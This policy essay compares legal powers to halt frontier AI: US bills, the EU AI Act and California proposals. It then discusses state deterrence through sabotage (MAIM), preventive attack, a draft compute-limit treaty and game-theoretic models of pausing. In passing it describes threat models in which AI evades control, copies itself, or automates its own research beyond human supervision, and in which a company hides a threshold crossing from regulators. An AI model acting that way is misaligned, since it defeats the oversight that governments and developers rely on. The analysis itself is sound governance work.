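| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission, usually after an evaluation | No fixed timetable | From risk reduction to withdrawal from the market | EU courts; the measure normally stands meanwhile |
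| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | 10 deaths, $100 million of damage, or listed signs of lost control | Homeland Security, after determining that an incident has occurred | As soon as practicable after an order | From suspending accounts to shutdown | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days, order stands meanwhile; appeals court within 60 days of the order |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Commerce Department, on a preliminary determination and then a written finding | On delivery of the order | Any restriction on development, release or internal use | Hearing; court review after a final order |
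| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Same numbers, from three listed causes | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | After the judge rules | Suspension | The company is already before a court |
| California emergency order (recommendation) | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing human control | State officials, on compelling evidence | At once | Least restrictive measure that works | Court review; order stands unless a judge suspends it |
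| California research cap (recommendation) | Computing power for automated research reaches a limit | State officials, from company disclosures | Before any emergency | A limit on one kind of work | For the legislature to settle |

### A year without an accident

Suppose AI's share of a company's research rises by the same amount each month, from 30% on 1 January to 95% on 31 December. Nobody is hurt, no model escapes and the company keeps its best systems to itself. Under the earlier formula, research is twice as fast by mid-July as in January, and 14 times as fast by the end of the year. The real increase would be smaller, but the company would still be changing faster than any outsider could follow.

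The Kill Switch Act would never be triggered, because there would be no deaths, damage or sign of lost control. The bill might not even cover the models doing the research, because it applies to companies that offer a system to third parties.

Under the AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would need to show a judge an imminent danger of a catastrophe from a listed cause. It probably could not do so at any point in the year. The department would have a better chance under the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would assess the largest companies at least every six months, and an evaluator might conclude in the autumn that the next model could evade control and kill people. If the secretary read "present or impending" literally, an order could follow within days. But the harm would still have to come from a single incident, so a gradual gain in the company's power over everyone else would not count,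 however large.

A California emergency order might also come late in the year if evaluators found evidence that people could no longer supervise the work. The EU's duties would apply from January if the company had a model on the European market, and the Commission could ask questions throughout. It could also withdraw that model, but this would do little to stop research on unreleased ones.

California's cap is the only power designed for this case, and when it takes effect depends on where the state sets the limit. For simplicity, we assume that the limit applies directly to AI's share of the research and that companies report at the end of each quarter.

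| Limit on AI's share | When the company crosses it | First report that shows it | AI's share by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Late April | End of June | 62.5% |
| 80% | Early October | End of December | 95% |
| 90% | Early December | End of December | 95% |

A company that obeyed the law would stop at the limit without waiting for a report. The delay in reporting matters if the company hides the crossing or disputes the measurement. With a limit of 80%, officials would find out on the last day of the year. With reports every two weeks, they would find out by mid-October, when AI's share would still be below 84%.

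### How high to set the bar

Supporters of a high bar worry first about mistaken halts. Almost every model has some weakness that a clever user can exploit, so an official who halts models for any such weakness will halt many harmless ones. Opponents reply that a halt can be short. If an 18-day suspension costs $1 billion and a disaster would cost $50 billion more than the suspension, suspending the model is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 2%. A one-day pause that costs $50 million is worthwhile above 0.1%. However, an official acting at 0.1% would pause about a thousand harmless models for every dangerous one, and the public would soon stop believing the warnings.

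Abuse of power is a more serious objection. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, and four months later another department of the same government shut off its best products without giving a reason. Nothing published shows that the June order was a reprisal, but a government wanting to punish a company could have used the same letter. Advocates of a low bar can answer that a law could let officials act on a modest risk but require them to publish reasons and face a judge within days. Anthropic's draft combines a high bar with a judge's approval in advance, and the risk of abuse is a much stronger argument for the judge than for the figure of 50 casualties. Seeking that approval would not have to be slow, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours.

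Halting a model also deprives people of a useful tool. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of users, and by now hospitals and power companies may depend on such systems. Lieu and Moran would have officials consider this risk and the option of moving users to an earlier version. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed available, which must have reduced the disruption. A cap on automated research would take nothing from today's users and might free some computing power to serve them, but it would delay any discoveries from that research, including new medicines.

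The last argument for a high bar is that halting American developers could help rivals abroad. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, citing competition from China. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and the government halts all of them for 45 days while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by a quarter. If the government halts only one company, the others keep most of the national lead. A short emergency order is therefore tolerable, but competition makes a permanent cap in one country harder to defend unless the rival accepts one too or the danger at home is greater than the danger of losing the lead.

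The case for a low bar is that some harm cannot be undone. A government can let a company restart a model it halted by mistake, but it may be unable to regain control of a system that has copied itself elsewhere, or to take back an advantage that a company has already used to protect itself from government action. Critics usually reply that fear of irreversible harm can justify almost any restriction, as it did for Vice-President Cheney. This is a strong objection to a total shutdown on thin evidence, but a much weaker one to disclosure rules and a limit on one kind of research, which officials can relax if the danger proves exaggerated.

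Even a low threshold has to be in force before the company reaches it. Wiblin thinks that full recursive self-improvement may become possible by summer 2027, and that any limit must take effect within three to nine months. He is campaigning for the plan and his forecast may be wrong, but the legislative calendar matters even if he is off by six months. An ordinary California bill signed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect immediately but needs two-thirds of the votes in each house, and Democrats hold slightly more than that share of the seats.

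## Rival states: threats of sabotage and treaty enforcement

The American and Chinese governments cannot order each other's AI laboratories to stop. A government that fears a rival's AI programme can either threaten to damage it or negotiate limits that bind both sides. Researchers published detailed versions of both approaches in 2025. The threats would focus on the point at which AI takes over AI research, which may be very close to the danger. The proposed treaty would ban even some training runs smaller than those used to build many models already in use.

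### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

The best-known proposal based on threats is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole access to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Since no rival could trust a promise not to do this, major powers would sabotage any project that seemed close to success. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the cold war's mutual assured destruction.

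Hendrycks and Khoja's example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. They think a recursion is the most plausible route to an overwhelming lead. Human supervision would also be at its weakest during a recursion, so even the leading state's allies would have reason to fear that the state might lose control of its AI.

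The proposed responses escalate in steps. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on AI facilities, and might finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would warn the rival and give it a chance to back down. Meanwhile, the two governments would discuss which actions would provoke a response and develop ways to inspect each other's projects.

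IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects and a recommendation that they make the standoff more stable. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation fails, since states might sabotage each other without reaching stability. IAPS adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

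So far, there is little evidence for the prediction. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but as part of its war with the United States, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Whether rivals could see the line being crossed

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis applied his point about salami tactics to this line, arguing that AI would speed up AI research gradually. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that.

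Events at Anthropic in 2026 support him, since even METR's inside access did not settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A foreign intelligence service would probably have to make that judgement with less access.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were engineering the next generation with no human help. That extreme case is fairly clear, but a company might move towards it over years, removing people from one task at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. Abecassis notes that others think it could happen too fast for a response. Under the seven-month response time used earlier, a six-month recursion would be too fast, though a government that had prepared its sabotage in advance might need only weeks.

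Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, stress that an AI project is much harder to watch than a missile launch. Radar and satellites can detect a launch and show where it came from. An AI developer might hide its computers or spread them over many sites, and even a rival who found them all would not know how capable the AI was. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories are poorly protected against foreign spies. This is a good answer to the problem of finding the data centres, but a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, might look much like ordinary work from outside.

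The proposal would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a believable threat to obtain the inspections. It is not completely circular, because spies can provide some evidence and, as Vattel suggested, a suspicious neighbour can ask for an explanation before it has confirmed its suspicion. But if the first demand for inspections rests on weak evidence, the other side may reasonably suspect that the inspectors want its trade secrets.

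MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage states from hardening their AI projects so much that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation, and would treat such hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intent. But a harmless developer would also want strong security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, so strong security alone is very weak evidence of hostile intent.

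### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Even a well-timed attack might only slow a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy and move work to other sites. Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped AI development. If sabotage delays both sides by three months, the leader is still ahead.

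In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Suppose a project costs 50 and success is worth 1,000. If sabotage stops nine such projects in ten, trying is still worth 50 on average after subtracting the cost. In this example, the threat deters a state that cares only about the average outcome if sabotage works more than 95% of the time, or if the attacker also destroys something else the state values.

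Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods may push the rival towards safer ones. The rival must also spend money on protection, and if it ignores every warning, others learn how determined it is. They want MAIM to allow some years for setting up a more verifiable arrangement, which a series of delays could do. But punishing a rival more broadly to strengthen the threat would also make war more likely.

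A state might be afraid to attack at all. Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague lines by citing the American threat of nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that this threat could also deter sabotage of American AI projects. China might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Rehman and colleagues also feared that poor intelligence would lead states to attack too early. If a government believes its rival will start a recursion within the next 12 months, with every date equally likely, it must attack within about five weeks to have a 90% chance of attacking first. That is nearly five months before the expected start. It would often hit a project that had not started a recursion and might never have done so.

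Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that it comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it does not show that preparing for sabotage reduces the danger. Schram's work on limited attacks suggests that the effect depends on whether the target believes a raid will stay limited.

Others at RAND would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from the newsletter of a RAND initiative, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its defences against AI-enabled attacks however fast AI advances. Better defences would help even if outsiders never noticed that a threshold for intervention had been crossed, but a superintelligence might find ways round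 them.

### When preventive attack becomes likely

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, examined when the race might lead to war. They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Their framework, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, has four variables:

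- the character of the expected shift in power
- how well each preventive strategy would work
- what each strategy would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

A state is most likely to attack if it expects a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and thinks force is worth using to prevent its decline. This is close to Powell's condition for war. With AGI, the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

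RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applied the framework to three scenarios. It found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is in tension with MAIM, in which the attacker is mostly the state that is behind. A state with AGI may be more willing to attack because it already knows what AGI is worth and may have better weapons, whereas a state that is behind would have to risk war on a forecast. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

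*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that states would go to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may be unable to eliminate a rival's programme. They also seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if they could see that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. They could also miscalculate in a crisis if they had to absorb large amounts of AI-generated data quickly.

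Leaders' beliefs therefore matter as much as the technology. Leaders who think advanced AI is a fantasy are unlikely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to guard against losing control of it. MAIM requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to make their threats believable, but leaders who take it that seriously could also decide that a full preventive war is worth fighting.

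### Whether seeking dominance is an act of war

Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They regard threats to sabotage such a project as self-defence.

This is wrong as a description of present law, or at least far ahead of it. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence against armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself unless that state has accepted a limit. Hendrycks and Khoja say that people do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change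 as national security experts come to understand the danger.

Their claim is better understood as a moral argument for preventive force, so it has to meet the five conditions set out earlier, all of which are in dispute.

| Condition | What a defender of sabotage would have to show | What a critic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm is probable | This project would probably escape control, or give its owner a decisive advantage that it would use | Rivals could catch up, steal the model or still retaliate with nuclear weapons |
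| Waiting makes it much harder to stop | Superintelligence would arrive before others could respond to clearer evidence | Outsiders could safely wait for that evidence |
| Milder means will fail | The rival refused talks, inspections and limits that the intervener would also accept | An untried measure has a reasonable chance |
| The attack is proportionate | It would stop the project for long enough to matter, spare civilians and stay limited | It would achieve little, or carry too great a risk of war |
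| The intervener has authority | Someone other than the intervener has approved the action, or will judge it afterwards | The intervener is judging its own case |

The claim assumes that seeking superintelligence amounts to seeking dominance, but a government might pursue it out of fear that someone else will build it first. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. That explains why Russia would be afraid, but is not evidence that the United States intends to attack it. Walzer's test requires signs of such an intention, and without them the argument comes close to Gentili's view that states may decide for themselves what to fear.

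The danger of losing control of advanced AI gives rival states a stronger argument for intervening, because it applies even if nobody intends harm. If a project might kill people everywhere, its owner has no right to impose that risk on everyone else, however good its motives. But a state that relies on this argument must limit its own work too. If it destroys a rival's project that has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, then runs an equally dangerous one a year later, it has not removed the danger.

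Authority is hard to obtain from existing institutions, since the United States, China and Russia could each veto a Security Council resolution against itself.

The case for sabotage would be strongest against a secret, fully automated project whose owner had refused inspections that the intervening state had offered to accept as well. Even then, disabling machines would be much easier to justify than bombing a site where people work. The argument does not support attacking an ordinary training run merely because the company hopes to build superintelligence one day.

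### A treaty that draws its lines early

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt AI progress well before AI could take over AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in almost every other country. The halt would last until researchers had shown that they could control superintelligence, which might take decades.

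| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approved methods only; American and Chinese inspectors must both consent in writing |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips | Register it and move it to a monitored site within 120 days |

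Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. At that rate, one unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24. The limit on cluster size therefore makes it harder to cheat on the training limit, although someone might try to link several small clusters.

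People could keep using existing AI, and regulators could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The treaty would also restrict research into better general AI methods. Scher and colleagues accept that such a ban is normally a bad idea, but they cite estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. If that continued, developers might eventually be able to train a dangerous model on consumer hardware, which governments could hardly monitor without watching everyone's computers.

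They set the lines early because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce the first dangerous model. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Waiting would also let more chips spread beyond their reach.

The margin shrinks if nobody signs the treaty. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when the limit was proposed, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. If methods have since improved at the usual rate, a developer could now match it with about 10^24 operations, which is the limit itself.

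Lines this early catch many harmless projects and delay whatever benefits more capable AI would bring, including scientific discoveries that might save lives. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because even a 10% risk of human extinction would be unacceptable. A reader who puts the risk at one in 10,000, or thinks we need more capable AI to learn how to control it, could reasonably reject the treaty.

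The treaty would leave the chips in existence, so a state that expelled the inspectors could resume quickly. At the useful speed estimated earlier for an H100, 100,000 of these chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The resulting model might still be far from superintelligence, but other states would have little time to find out. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might extend the warning time to a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

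### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. A member could act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or intended to do so imminently. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

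The intervener would have to say publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the treaty as a pretext for regime change. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

Enforcement under the draft treaty is easier to defend than MAIM because the intervener would be bound by the same limits as its target, and members would have agreed in advance to the conditions for using force. The draft also avoids the need to prove intent by treating any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. That presumption is reasonable for a government that signed the treaty and then hid a data centre, but much harder to apply to a country that never signed. A treaty cannot normally bind states that have not consented to it, and the UN Charter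 overrides other treaties. Article XII invokes the Charter's right of self-defence, but that does not settle whether the right covers a danger of this kind.

Enforcement would be weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which could order a surprise inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had misused force. A refusal would be informative, and each side would still have its own intelligence services, but they would then be close to the situation MAIM describes. It is also doubtful that an American president would honour a promise not to retaliate after a Chinese missile hit a data centre in Virginia.

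The draft defends open talk of force by arguing that rivals are easier to deter when they know what to expect. This is sensible if governments also set up the slower process of inspections and sanctions. If they adopted only Article XII, they would have permission to attack without the evidence meant to justify it.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium often argue that each state would do better to race, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested this argument in a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control the resulting AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A state that wins after pausing avoids this risk.

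A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C*. Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and *P* a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The model also includes σ, which measures uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures the advantage of racing against a paused rival. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

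*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)](1 − *e*^−*B*)(1 − *P*) − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is still better when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)](*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. If two states are equal, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The table applies the formulas to different leads.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Outcome depends on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
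|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Where the outcome depends on trust, each state prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to. If two equal states put *C* at 2, each should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the other will. At *C* = 5, 20% is enough. Inspections can therefore make a pause possible by changing what each side expects the other to do, even if they do not change anyone's view of the danger.

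A smaller prize also makes a joint pause easier to sustain. If *W* falls to 0.7, two equal states can hold to one once *C* exceeds 0.8. Greater uncertainty has much the same effect, because racing then improves a state's chances less. These thresholds assume that racing carries a 15% risk. If it carried only a 5% risk, and sped states up correspondingly less, *C* would have to exceed 2.9 for a joint pause to hold when *W* is 1.

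The model shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, but it does not show that the United States and China are near a pause. It has two players who each choose once, and pausing means developing superintelligence with maximum care, so one of them still wins. The MIRI treaty would stop both countries from building it at all. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite expert statements, safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe. But polls are weak evidence of how a government would weigh that danger against losing to a rival.

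A competing model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reaches the bleaker result that the size of the possible disaster has no effect on when a state deploys AGI. In this model, a state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can avoid a war, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reluctant the state is to strike first.

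The two models differ on how much one state's restraint reduces the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12% if one of two equal states pauses while the other races, but it falls to zero if both pause. Fear of disaster therefore does little to justify pausing alone unless it is very great, but it can justify a pause that each side can check. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly found that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

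### Red lines at the United Nations

On 22 September 2025, more than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits with robust enforcement. They suggested, for example, keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice of limits to governments.

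Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that July. China has been more willing than the United States to support new institutions, but it might not let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

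The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which would help them choose a threshold, but neither body can impose limits or carry out inspections.

Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not concluded the agreement the signatories wanted. The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up any AI capability it wanted, and the statement included no way to verify compliance.
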